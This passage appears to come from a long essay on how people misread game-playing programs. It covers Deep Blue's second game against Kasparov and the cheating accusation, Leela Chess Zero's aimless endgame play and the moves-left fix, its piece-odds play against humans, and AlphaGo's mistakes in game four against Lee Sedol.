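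In the merged story, one random move explains Kasparov's awe, his accusation and his defeat, which is simpler than what happened. Reporters also wrongly blamed the game-two move on a bug. When Albert Silver gave the position to the leading engines of 2015, they all chose the move that Deep Blue had played. Like the Toronto masters, the reporters mistook a good move for an error.

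## Deep Blue's game two and the charge of human help

Kasparov lost game two on 4 May 1997, the day after Deep Blue ended game one with a random move. He accused IBM of cheating because he thought Deep Blue's moves 36 and 37 were beyond any computer and that a strong human might have chosen them. At the end of the game he made the opposite mistake of trusting the machine too much. Deep Blue's last move let him draw, but he resigned, apparently because he assumed that the machine could not have overlooked a draw.

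### The pawns on offer

After 35 moves, with White to play, these pieces were on the board:

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White (Deep Blue)** | g1 | f2 | a1, a2 | c2 | a4, b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3 |
| **Black (Kasparov)** | g8 | e8 | a8, c8 | d6 | a6, b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6 |

Material is level, but White has more space. The obvious move is 36.Qb6, which attacks the pawn on a6 and the bishop on d6. The Independent reported that grandmasters watching the game predicted it, followed by 36...Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6, which wins two pawns.

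Black then has 38...e4, which frees e5 for the black queen and opens the bishop's diagonal towards the white king while White's queen is far away on a6. In his 1997 notes, which Albert Silver reprinted, John Nunn calls 36.Qb6 wrong because Black gets considerable counterplay for the two pawns. Silver describes such bait as one of Kasparov's methods. Engines of the time took material too readily, so he could steer them by offering a pawn that was a mistake to take.

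Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then played 37.Be4. The bishop occupied the square that Black's e-pawn had to advance to, which prevented Black's counterplay. Black had a weak pawn on b5 and a bishop that had to stay on d6 to stop White's d-pawn, so White had plenty of time to bring the queen and a rook in along the a-column. Nunn called 37.Be4 "a cruel move". It looked like the choice of a grandmaster who passes up material to keep the opponent helpless.

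Nunn was surprised too, because the commercial engines Fritz and Hiarcs readily took the material. He asked whether Deep Blue had rejected the pawns after very deep analysis or whether there was "some subtle programming involved". In both explanations, the cause is inside the program.

### Why Kasparov suspected a human

Kasparov voiced his suspicion publicly after game three. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he kept repeating that he "knew" how computers played. He could not understand how a machine could find 37.Be4, a move he thought only the world's best players could find, and then miss an easy draw eight moves later. A hidden grandmaster would explain both, since a person can understand a position well and still overlook a long series of checks.

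Schaeffer and Plaat answered that Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find the consequences of 37.Be4, but the draw was a few plies beyond its reach. Kasparov was judging the machine as he would a person, whose good and bad moves usually reflect one level of skill. An engine's moves can vary far more in quality, depending on what falls outside its search.

Kasparov's assistants had other reasons for suspicion. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall in *A new era*, an account from inside his camp, that Deep Blue had taken three to four minutes over every move until it spent fifteen on move 35. Its style had also changed overnight from materialistic to positional. They wondered whether IBM had made the machine play in its old style in game one to mislead them.

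That evening they entered positions from the game into their own computers to see if these would choose the same moves. If they did, that would be strong evidence that Deep Blue had played without human help. A different move would be little evidence of cheating, because a slower engine with a different evaluation can easily choose another move.

The irregular timing is also weak evidence of human help, since engines commonly search for longer when the score of their preferred move drops. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) compares Deep Blue's logs with a modern engine and reports that Deep Blue's longest think in game four took over nine minutes. It produced 24.b4, which Nunn called "a very ugly move" and which a grandmaster is unlikely to have suggested.

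The match arrangements gave Kasparov reason to worry. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, an interview 27 years after the match, he told Doggers that IBM was both his opponent and the organiser. He also recalled that the computer had crashed and restarted during play, and that even an observer as expert as Ken Thompson could not check what happened then. He did not connect a crash with game two, however. Someone could have interfered under these arrangements, but the only evidence that anyone did was Kasparov's belief that no machine could have found the moves.

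### The log for move 37

IBM later published Deep Blue's logs, and Hyatt posted the entry for move 37. The scores are in hundredths of a pawn, and the times are in seconds.

| Depth | Time | Leading move | Score | Start of the expected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | Qb6 | 53 | 37...Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+ Kh8 40.Be4 |
| 10 | 33 | Qb6 | 55 | 37...Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+ Kh8 40.Be4 |
| 11 | 182 | Be4, after Qb6 fell to 32 | 37 | 37...Rcb8 38.g3 Qd8 39.Ra6 |
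| 12 | 199 | Be4, when time ran out | 37 | 37...Rcb8 38.g3 Qd8 39.Kg2 |

Deep Blue preferred Qb6, the move everyone expected of a computer, until its search reached depth 11. There it found a better reply for Black, and the score of Qb6 dropped from 55 to 32. The program then checked the alternatives and found that Be4 scored 37.

Be4 became the top-scoring move only because the score for Qb6 had fallen. Be4 scored 37, below the 55 that Qb6 had held a moment before, so the search's evaluation of White's position had dropped. The final margin between the two moves was five hundredths of a pawn. The log shows only this small difference in scores, though Kasparov wrote a week after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

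White also had no pawn to refuse by move 37. The exchange on b5 had removed the pawn on a6, and White takes no pawn in either line the log gives for 37.Qb6. Hyatt also says Kasparov was wrong to think 37.Qb6 won a pawn. The offer of two pawns came at move 36, and many accounts confuse this decision with the one at move 37. The plan of putting the bishop on e4 was not new at depth 11 either, since both earlier lines include it three moves later.

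The log does not show which reply lowered Deep Blue's score for Qb6. As with Kaissa's rook sacrifice, the move was chosen because a different one was refuted. Hyatt looked for the refutation by running the position on his own engine, Crafty. Its main line was at first 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Bc7 39.Qe6+, the same as Deep Blue's. One ply deeper it found 38...Ra8, which challenges White's remaining rook, and its score for Qb6 fell from +1.13 to +0.51. After 29 seconds it had switched to Be4, at +0.70. Deep Blue probably found the same rook move.

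Hyatt concluded that there was "nothing odd" in the log and that fast hardware explained it. Speed is most of the explanation, but the evaluation mattered too, since one that counted only material would have scored the printed lines for Qb6 as level. Campbell said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the team had added features to the chess chips before the 1997 match so that they recognised more patterns and assigned them values. Nunn's two guesses, deep analysis and subtle programming, were therefore both partly right.

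### Why the log could not settle the matter

If someone had overruled the machine to play 37.Be4, an unaltered log would show Qb6 ranked first when the bishop moved. The published entry shows Be4 moving ahead of Qb6 during the search, so either the program chose the move or someone changed the log.

The log alone cannot rule out the second possibility. In the comments under Albert Silver's article, Joel Benjamin pointed out that the logs showed each move as the program's choice, and a reader replied that IBM could "easily have added it before printing". IBM had written and kept the file, and had a commercial interest in what it showed.

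IBM's behaviour made the charge of human help harder to dismiss. According to *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, an anonymous repost of a news report from the end of the match, IBM officials agreed on the Saturday to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. After the last game, they said they would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public, though C. J. Tan, who led the team, suggested that parts might appear in scientific journals. The repost is a poor source, but it fits Kasparov's complaint, as another of Silver's readers recalled it, that IBM repeatedly agreed to hand over the logs and then refused.

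Benjamin had received copies of the logs in 1997, and he attributed the delay in publishing them to indifference, because "nobody cared other than a bunch of conspiracy theorists". Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, wrote that the logs came out roughly three years after IBM dismantled the machine. Indifference may well explain the delay, but if a neutral party had held a copy from that Saturday, anyone could later have compared it with the published version.

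IBM also declined a rematch. Campbell told Scientific American that the team had achieved its goal and wanted to move on. Because the machine had been dismantled, nobody could publicly test it on the position again. Even a working Deep Blue might have chosen a different move, since its parallel search did not always produce the same result.

A doubter could also point to conflicting reports of how long Deep Blue spent on 37.Be4. Schaeffer and Plaat reported in 1997 that it took roughly 15 minutes, and Kasparov told Doggers that he thought it was 14, but the log records 199 seconds. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the 15-minute think two moves earlier, before 35.Bxd6, a routine capture. If they are right, witnesses attached the long wait to the move that became famous. But a reader who already suspects tampering would have no reason to prefer this explanation.

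The best evidence that the logs are genuine comes from game four. In 1998 Nunn, using the best software he had, was convinced that Kasparov had missed a win with 51...d4. In 2014 Albert Silver gave the position to the engine Komodo 8, which quickly found that 52.Rh6 saves White. Deep Blue's log for that game already contains both moves. A forger working before IBM published the logs would have had to find a defence that a grandmaster with an engine had missed. This makes wholesale fabrication very hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that nobody altered a line in the log for game two.

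### What other engines chose

An engine that IBM had no part in building is a better referee than IBM's own log. Dann Corbit, in *Deep Blue*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, posted long engine analyses that chose both of Deep Blue's moves. Others ran tests of their own over the years, with mixed results:

| Engine | Position | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 8.0 (released 1996) | Move 37, within an hour in an emulator | Be4 |
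| Fritz 5.32 | Move 37 | Did not find Be4 |
| Crafty | Move 37, 29 seconds | Be4 |
| Fritz 9 | Move 36, 21 hours | Qb6 |
| Deep Shredder 9 | Move 36, 47 hours | Qb6, with axb5 second |
| Komodo 8 | Move 36, about two minutes | axb5 (+0.84) |
| Stockfish 14.1 | Move 37 | Be4 (+2.28), with Qb6 second (+0.64) |

The Rebel result is the strongest evidence against Kasparov's charge, because Rebel 8.0 was an ordinary PC program released before the match. A poster called dkl reported the test in Corbit's thread in 2021, but could not tell how many hours it would have taken on a 1996 computer. But if a PC program of the period could find the move, then Deep Blue, which was vastly faster, did not need a grandmaster's help to find it.

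The same poster tried an old version of Fritz, which failed, and suggested that this engine had shaped Kasparov's idea of computer chess. Fritz was "always a notorious pawn grabber". Kasparov's adviser Friedel worked with ChessBase, the company that sold Fritz, and the match commentators also used it. Kasparov's beliefs about computers may have mainly described Fritz.

For years, though, a careful doubter could still cite move 36 as support. Mader estimated in 2006 that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions in its almost seven minutes on 36.axb5. Fritz 9 and Deep Shredder 9 examined 75 billion and 66 billion, presumably with better evaluations, and both still ranked 36.Qb6 first. Mader found this "especially odd" because 36.axb5 fitted so well with the bishop move that followed.

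The lines in Mader's post make it look less odd. At its greatest search depth, Fritz 9 gave 36.Qb6 Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qf2 axb5 39.Be4. The queen goes to b6 and returns to f2 without taking the pawn on a6, and the bishop then lands on e4. This is Deep Blue's plan with two extra queen moves. Deep Shredder's score for 36.Qb6 fell from +1.39 to +0.52 as it searched deeper.

Analysis with Komodo 8 in 2015 confirmed that the order of moves hardly mattered. After 36.Qb6 Rd8, the engine's preferred move was 37.Be4, with an advantage of +0.97, about the same as for 36.axb5. Even if White takes on b5 first, the analysis gives 38.Qc6 as a strong continuation. Only the capture on a6 lets Black back into the game. Nunn therefore went too far in calling 36.Qb6 wrong, as did those who believed that Deep Blue had avoided a trap by finding the only good move.

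### The draw that Kasparov missed

Eight moves later, Deep Blue had invaded along the a-column as Nunn described. It then played 45.Ra6, attacking the black queen, and Kasparov resigned in this position:

| | King | Queen | Rook | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White (Deep Blue)** | f1 | c6 | a6 | e4 | b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3 |
| **Black (Kasparov)** | f7 | b6 | b8 | d6 | b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6 |

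Exchanging queens with 45...Qxc6 46.dxc6 gives White a winning passed pawn. But within days The Independent printed the saving move, 45...Qe3, which gives up the bishop on d6 to go after the white king. After 46.Qxd6 the white queen attacks the rook on b8, so Black moves it with 46...Re8. White is a bishop ahead, but its bishop on e4 is under attack.

If White saves the bishop with 47.Bf3, Black starts checking: 47...Qc1+ 48.Kf2 Qd2+ 49.Kg1 Qc1+ 50.Kh2 Qf4+. The king cannot escape the checks, so the game is a draw. White can instead make room for the king with 47.h4. Black then answers 47...h5, which prepares a check on g4 at the end of a long variation.

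Hyatt recalled in Corbit's thread that several people spent all night "using every computer we had" to convince everyone of the draw. During game three, Tan told the audience that the team had fed 45...Qe3 to Deep Blue, which judged the position a draw after several minutes. The program had missed the draw when choosing 45.Ra6, but could find it when it started searching two plies later and had more time.

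### Whether the position is still a draw

Later engines found a better try for White. After 46...Re8, the line continues 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6 Qxe4 49.d6, and the pawn attacks the rook while uncovering an attack on the black queen. According to a 2007 post based on analysis by the engine Rybka, White keeps a dangerous attack. In the 2017 thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL followed the line with Stockfish 8 and found that Black can take the pawn on f5 with check and then save the rook with ...Rd7. Stockfish scored the resulting position as 0.00, or equal.

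Tsvetkov, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, was not persuaded and maintained that White wins in 90% of all lines. Two other posters defended Black against Tsvetkov move by move, with takebacks allowed, and both held the draw. Tsvetkov then asked for a proof covering every variation. Nobody can supply one, because the final position has twenty pieces and complete tablebases stop at seven. The published analysis points firmly to a draw, without proving it. (One poster reports that Kasparov's 2017 book calls the position lost after all, which this analysis does not support.)

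Kasparov resigned after a serious mistake by Deep Blue, 45.Ra6. *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, an engine check on the TalkChess forum, estimates that the move worsened White's position by 1.74 pawns, compared with 0.63 for the king move before it, 44.Kf1. White could have kept a large advantage with 45.Qd7+. After 45.Ra6, Black could have played 45...Qe3, leaving the game about level at −0.10.

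### How trust hid the mistake

Kasparov told Doggers that he would have played 45...Qe3 against a human, but "against the machine I thought, of course it can't miss it." He took Deep Blue's choice of 45.Ra6 as evidence that no draw existed. But Deep Blue's search had stopped a few plies before the end of the checks, so its choice was not evidence of whether they led to a draw.

He was recalling this 27 years later, and the 1997 reports suggest that he had not seen the whole idea. Schaeffer and Plaat write that his team told him about the draw only at lunch the next day, and that he thought for five minutes before conceding that he had missed it. Perhaps he noticed the queen move during the game, assumed that the machine had an answer, and never looked as far as 46...Re8.

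It takes a great deal of trust to make resigning reasonable. Let p be the chance that Deep Blue had overlooked a draw, and q the chance that Kasparov would find it. Playing on was then worth

½ · p · q

points, and resigning was worth zero. Kaissa's gamble in Toronto would have risked something, but Kasparov had nothing on the board left to lose. With p at only 5% and q at 50%, continuing would have gained him 0.0125 points on average, a tiny amount but still more than nothing. The real cost was spending more time in a position that he found humiliating, and Schaeffer and Plaat think that is why he stopped.

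The missed draw also contributed to the accusation. Kasparov thought a machine good enough to play 37.Be4 should not have allowed a perpetual check, so the lapse looked to him like the work of a person. Twenty years later, a poster in Tsvetkov's thread still asked whether the weak 45.Ra6 was "a strong case" for human intervention, then conceded that it might show only that Stockfish was stronger than Deep Blue.

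Doggers told Kasparov that Hsu, in his book, attributed the lapse to a bug, and Kasparov replied that "somehow all these bugs work in their favor". Doggers pointed out that this one could have deprived IBM of a win. The horizon explanation doesn't require a bug, and it fits the machine's later evaluation of the position as a draw. Under either explanation, Kasparov had attributed the move to a calculation that Deep Blue never made.

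### The withdrawal and the apology

Kasparov withdrew the charge in *Deep Thinking*, which he wrote with Mig Greengard. He had always answered "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue cheated, but after twenty years of reflection and analysis, he writes, "my answer is now 'no'" (quoted in Schaeffer's 2017 review, *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*). In another passage, quoted in dkl's *Deep Blue*, he writes that he "was wrong" and owes the Deep Blue team "an apology".

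His reason is that other engines reproduced the moves. He writes that within five years commercial programs on standard servers could find all of Deep Blue's best moves, and that the engine on his laptop slightly favoured 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds. Five years is too short for move 36, where Fritz 9 and Deep Shredder 9 still chose differently in 2006. He also describes the moves as "unique only for the time", but Rebel 8.0 gives reason to doubt that 37.Be4 was unique even then.

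The passage does not mention the logs, which had been public for about seventeen years by then. The logs had not persuaded Kasparov, but an ordinary engine could, because he could run it himself and no one at IBM had touched it.

In the interview with Doggers, Kasparov did not repeat the accusation and called the affair "water under the bridge", but he complained that IBM "failed to actually explain" 37.Be4. As he remembers it, the machine could have won two or three pawns, and someone told him that taking them was too dangerous. He objected that danger is a human evaluation and asked to see the numbers, with a penalty of around 250 to weigh against the 300 for three pawns.

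His objection was fair. "Too dangerous" is a bad explanation because it describes the decision as a person would have made it. But the penalty he wanted to see does not appear in the log for move 37, because White wins no pawns in the lines listed for Qb6. The comparison he had in mind applies to move 36, when White could have won the pawns. Mader read that move's log entry and reported how long Deep Blue had searched, but did not give the scores.

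## Leela Chess Zero and AlphaGo: odd play from engines that maximise the chance of winning

Kasparov misjudged Deep Blue partly because he expected a computer to grab material. Engines that learn from the results of games have surprised people in the opposite way, by sometimes giving material away for no visible reason. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design and trained with computer time donated by volunteers. Between about 2018 and 2020, people who followed its games noticed that it often finished won positions strangely. It still won, but it gave up pieces, and when a pawn reached the last row it sometimes took a knight or a rook instead of a queen, the strongest piece.

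Tanseco (2019), in *Lc0 Weird Endgame Play When Ahead in Material*, posted a game between two of Leela's networks and asked whether the engine had a bug. "Its winning style seems to be that of a drunkard", he wrote. By move 62, White had captured Black's queen and last rook, leaving White with a queen, a rook and four pawns against Black's four pawns. A club player would normally force checkmate from there within about ten moves.

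White instead promoted a pawn to a knight on move 74, and moved that knight 50 times in the next 54 moves. On move 96 it promoted another pawn to a knight. The game record stops at move 130 with a win for White but no checkmate. Ten minutes after Tanseco asked, another user replied that this was "typical for lc0".

### Mockery, caution or a bug

People commonly called this behaviour "trolling", meaning that Leela was taunting its opponent. International Master Danny Rensch of Chess.com analysed Leela's win over the engine Chiron in *The Day Leela Changed Computer Chess*, subtitled "Can an artificial intelligence learn to troll?" A Lichess thread is titled *lmao Leelas sense of humor to sacrifice 3 queens before checkmating*. Both are playful, so they are weak evidence that anyone seriously believed Leela was mocking its opponent.

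In *Theory*, a post about the Chiron game, SmurfOnSteroids proposed a serious alternative, that Leela gave up queens and promoted to a rook and a knight so that it would not have to calculate how to avoid stalemate. Stalemate is a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, so a player with a large advantage can throw away a win by allowing it. The poster did the same as Leela in fast games to save time and energy.

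Another user, Teo222, answered that this was "anthropomorphizing the program to a hilarious degree". Teo222 blamed a faulty connection to the endgame tablebases and said the engine could identify a won position but could not follow the shortest win, which was "a bug at best".

Neither theory fits Tanseco's game. At both promotions, Black had two pawns that were free to move, so a new queen could not have caused stalemate. Making fifty knight moves doesn't save effort either. Ten pieces were still on the board at the end, too many for a complete tablebase. White also gave up no pieces after move 62, so even Tanseco's description fits other games better than the one he attached.

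Tablebases may still have contributed through training. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, a user complained that a recent network played "in a completely aimless manner" with a king and queen against a lone king, one of the easiest endings to win. A reply called this a side effect of "TB rescoring". As another poster understood it, once a training game reached five pieces, the developers replaced its actual result with the tablebase result. The network would learn sooner which positions were won, but the poster wondered whether it would still learn how to finish them.

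Teo222 was therefore close to the cause. Leela could identify a win but did not favour shorter wins over longer ones. Calling this a bug assumes that someone intended it to favour shorter wins.

### Why a quick mate earned nothing extra

Leela rates positions on AlphaZero's scale, from −1 to +1. Suppose the engine estimates that a move leading to a quick mate wins 99.8% of the time and otherwise draws. A second move promotes a pawn to a knight and takes much longer to win, but its estimated chance of winning is 99.9%, again with a draw otherwise. The moves' values are 0.998 and 0.999. If training rewards only the result, a faster win earns no extra reward, so on these numbers the engine should promote to a knight.

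The extra 0.1% may not be real, because a neural network's estimates are not accurate to a thousandth. When nearly every move wins, small errors in the estimates largely decide which one the engine plays. This can happen turn after turn, so a knight can wander for fifty moves without the engine ever playing a move that it scores as worse than the alternatives. Sacrificing a queen is equally harmless if the remaining pieces are enough to win.

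The behaviour is therefore odd but not a programming error. Classical engines usually avoid it because their programmers made them score a quick mate higher than a slow one.

### The moves-left output

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a remedy, a new network output called the "moves left head", which predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers wanted the search to use this prediction to win in fewer moves, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". They also planned to use it in the training games so that new networks would learn not to shuffle.

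Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how the prediction affects the choice of move. The engine adds a bonus to a move's score, which in a winning position is roughly

bonus = min(s × d, 0.03) × (1.65Q − 0.65Q²)

where d is the number of plies by which the move should shorten the game, s is a setting called the slope, and Q is the value of the position. The bonus applies only when Q is above 0.80. When a win is nearly certain, Q is close to 1 and so is the second bracket. The slope was 0.0027 in the settings that Leela Chess Zero used for the final of a computer championship. If the quick mate shortens the game by ten plies and the knight promotion leaves its length unchanged, the scores become:

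| Move | Value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick mate | 0.998 | 10 × 0.0027 = 0.027 | 1.025 |
| Knight promotion | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |

The quick mate now scores higher than the slower win. Capping the bonus at 0.03 stops the engine from taking large risks to save time. A quick line valued at 0.95 would reach 0.98 with the full bonus, and the slower win would still score higher.

In April 2020, Karlson Pfannschmidt posted much stronger settings for an early test in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, with a ceiling of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3. He told users to expect "much less shuffling in won positions". With a ceiling that high, the bonus could in principle outweigh a real difference in the chance of winning.

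A year later, Brian Richardson reported in the thread *Lc0 Game Length* that the new output did not seem to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce the trolling. This is one user's impression, without a count of games, but it is what one would expect if the odd play came from a missing preference for short wins. Leela had lost few points by shuffling, so reducing it did little to improve her results.

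### What a tablebase counts as a mistake

Aimless play in a won endgame looks like incompetence, and researchers can use tablebases to check whether it is. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on every three- and four-piece position in nine types of endgame where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that delayed checkmate by thirty moves but kept the win counted as correct.

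They compared a weak network, from soon after training began, with a strong one. For each they recorded the choice of the network alone and the choice after a search of 400 simulated continuations. These are the results for four pieces (both sides also have a king):

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network with search | Strong network alone | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
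| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or roughly one in 29,000. With three pieces it made none. An engine this accurate is not shuffling because it can't tell which moves win. (The test used a version from after the moves-left change, so it does not measure the networks of 2018 and 2019.)

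Real mistakes did occur, and on the board they would look much like shuffling. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. The network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the better winning move at 0.85, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to reverse that order. A spectator would see a quiet king move either way, and only the tablebase shows which one gave up the win.

Haque and colleagues left it to future work to measure how often the engine preserves a win while moving further from mate, and how often it then runs into the fifty-move rule. Under that rule, a player who shuffles for too long can let a won game end in a draw.

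### A pawn that neither engine chose to give up

On the question-and-answer site Chess Stack Exchange, a viewer asked about a game that Leela won against Stockfish in October 2018. The game began 1.f4 Nh6 2.f5 Nxf5 3.Nf3 Nh6 4.Ng1 Ng8, which returned every piece to its starting square and left White a pawn down. The viewer guessed that Leela had given away the pawn "maybe to show off its superiority".

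Leela had not chosen any of the four moves. The organisers wanted White to start a pawn down, so they made both engines play a preset opening. One answer said that Leela would never play 1.f4 if left to itself. The viewer had already quoted Chess.com's summary of the game, which says that Leela started a pawn down in an "odds-chess position".

Leela's moves did not come from a search, so analysing its search could not have corrected this reading. Only checking the rules of the event could have done that. Engine tournaments often use preset openings to add variety and reduce draws, so anyone who looks for intent in an engine's first moves is likely to make the same error.

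The viewer also found it hard to believe that Stockfish had played 9...Qd8, returning its queen home one move after giving check on h4. The check was the mistake, and the retreat was a sensible way to limit the damage. Stockfish had calculated that the check would win a rook, because after 9.g3 the queen can check again on e4 and then capture on h1. But White can then trap the queen. The person who answered ran a newer Stockfish on the position, and it still selected the check at depth 28 but switched to a different move at depth 29. The engine had pruned the line in which White gives up the rook, because the sacrifice scores badly until the search goes a few plies deeper.

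### When a bad-looking move does have a purpose

Some of Leela's strange moves do have a point. The project runs versions on Lichess that play against people and start without a knight, a rook or a queen. A side that starts a queen down is lost against perfect play, so an engine that assumed perfect replies would score almost every move as equally hopeless. To choose well, the engine has to estimate what mistakes its opponent will make.

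The developers first supplied this with a setting called "contempt", which is a number that the user types in, although the name suggests an attitude. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) defines it for White as White's rating minus Black's. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that if the user enters a gap of 400 rating points, Leela looks for correspondingly sharper play.

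The developers later trained special networks. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the training games were played a knight down, between the contempt version and an engine that imitates strong human play. The resulting values reflect how often a human-like opponent errs. Kaissa's minimax search left out this probability when it gave up its rook in 1977.

Suppose an engine giving knight odds can either exchange a pair of pieces or retreat. The exchange is objectively better, but it simplifies the game, and a grandmaster would then convert the extra knight so reliably that the engine would average only 0.10 points. The retreat is objectively worse, but it keeps the position complicated and would average 0.35 points against the same grandmaster. These numbers are invented, but *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess blog post, shows Leela retreating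 in this way to avoid an exchange. The post says an opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish the move. It also shows Leela choosing pawn structures that few people have ever played.

The blog post explains this as a plan in which Leela "knows" that people are uncomfortable in such positions and drags them there. This explanation goes further than the evidence, because the training could produce the same choices without the engine representing anything about comfort. It still predicts the moves well, since the developers trained this version to do what the post describes.

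The method is effective. Marcogio9 reports that the new network, playing a knight down, scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

In March 2026, grandmaster Larry Kaufman described a harder test in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela played fast games without its queen, while its human opponents gave up only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, and Kaufman then gave the humans an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually won the prize by 20 points to 14.

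Kaufman noticed that Leela often steered the game into closed positions, where the human could not easily make progress without giving material back. It also tended to allow a draw by repetition while still far behind. Both tendencies make sense for an engine that is likely to lose.

Even in these games, an odd move can simply be a misjudgement. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that Leela's ordinary networks played badly when several pieces were missing, especially bishops. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses, presumably because such positions were rare in its training. A spectator who had learned that Leela's odd moves were clever traps would have read too much into these.

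### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

The same objective produced strange moves in Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and the size of the win doesn't matter. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, and won the first three. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reported that many commentators suspected errors in game two when AlphaGo made surprising moves, which later turned out to give it an advantage.

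In game four, on 13 March, Lee played move 78, wedging a stone between AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo answered badly and then played a series of moves that looked pointless. Yoon (2016), in *Go champion strikes back to score first victory against AI*, called them "strange", putting the word in quotation marks. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Commentators seem to have hesitated to call these moves mistakes. The Verge's report, *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, says they wondered whether the baffling moves were errors or unusual strategies that "would come good in the end", as had often happened that week, but it does not name or quote any of them. The nearest thing to direct testimony is from Song Taegon, the professional who commentated in Korean. He said, in remarks the American Go E-Journal printed after the game, that people had started to rethink moves they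 used to consider bad. This supports The Verge's account, although Song was not talking about the bad moves of game four in particular.

If they did hesitate, that was reasonable, because three days earlier they had called AlphaGo's moves errors and had been wrong. But a program's record is mostly evidence about positions it evaluates correctly, and AlphaGo had just reached one it evaluated incorrectly.

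### What the value estimates showed

During the game, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". He then corrected this in tweets that *Human outsmarts AI* reprints, saying that AlphaGo had gone wrong on move 79 and "only came to that realisation" about eight moves later. He added that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

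For about eight moves, the estimate was badly wrong. AlphaGo's numbers showed it comfortably ahead, so anyone looking at them might have concluded that the odd moves were part of a sound plan. The estimate became useful for dating the mistake only when it fell, and it did not explain the mistake. After the game Hassabis told reporters, "We're not sure what happened yet" (quoted in ZME Science, 2016).

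A partial explanation came later, when a poster in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalled an interview in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo had given Lee's move less than one chance in 10,000. At that probability, the search would hardly have examined the wedge before Lee played it. The masters in Toronto had missed a queen sacrifice in much the same way. Lee reached a similar conclusion from the game alone. According to DW, he told reporters that AlphaGo responded badly to unexpected moves.

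Lee's move may have received too much credit. The Chinese professional Gu Li reportedly called it divine, but another post in the same thread says that two live commentators could not make it work if AlphaGo answered correctly. In 2020, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* reviewed the game with the newer engine KataGo, which kept a comfortable lead for AlphaGo's side after move 78. The move won the game because AlphaGo answered it incorrectly.

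### Why a losing program plays desperate moves

The moves after 87 have a different cause from the mistake on move 79. By then AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was low, and it was still choosing whichever move gave the best chance. Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University, explained in a post quoted by 9to5Google that when every reasonable move probably loses, the program plays moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent answers at exactly the right point.

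An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Programs of this type score a move by averaging the results of many simulated continuations. Suppose that a solid move wins in 5% of them. A crude threat has one correct answer, after which AlphaGo's chance falls to 1%, while any other answer raises it to 90%. If 92 of every 100 simulations follow the correct answer, the threat scores

0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 90% ≈ 8%,

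and the program prefers it to the solid move. A professional will see the correct answer every time, so the real chance is 1%. The failed threat may also cost territory, but losing by thirty points counts the same as losing by half a point.

A program that is ahead does the opposite. AlphaGo should give up territory whenever that makes winning more likely, just as AlphaZero should pass up a queen for a surer win. Professionals would call such a move slack, and someone who judged the game by territory would think the program was throwing away its lead.

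Both AlphaGo's desperate moves and Leela's odds play come from losing positions, where the program can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Leela is better at predicting those mistakes. Its odds networks learned from games against an imitation of strong human players, so its traps tend to be ones that people fall into. AlphaGo had no such model of Lee, and a much weaker player could have solved the problems it set him.

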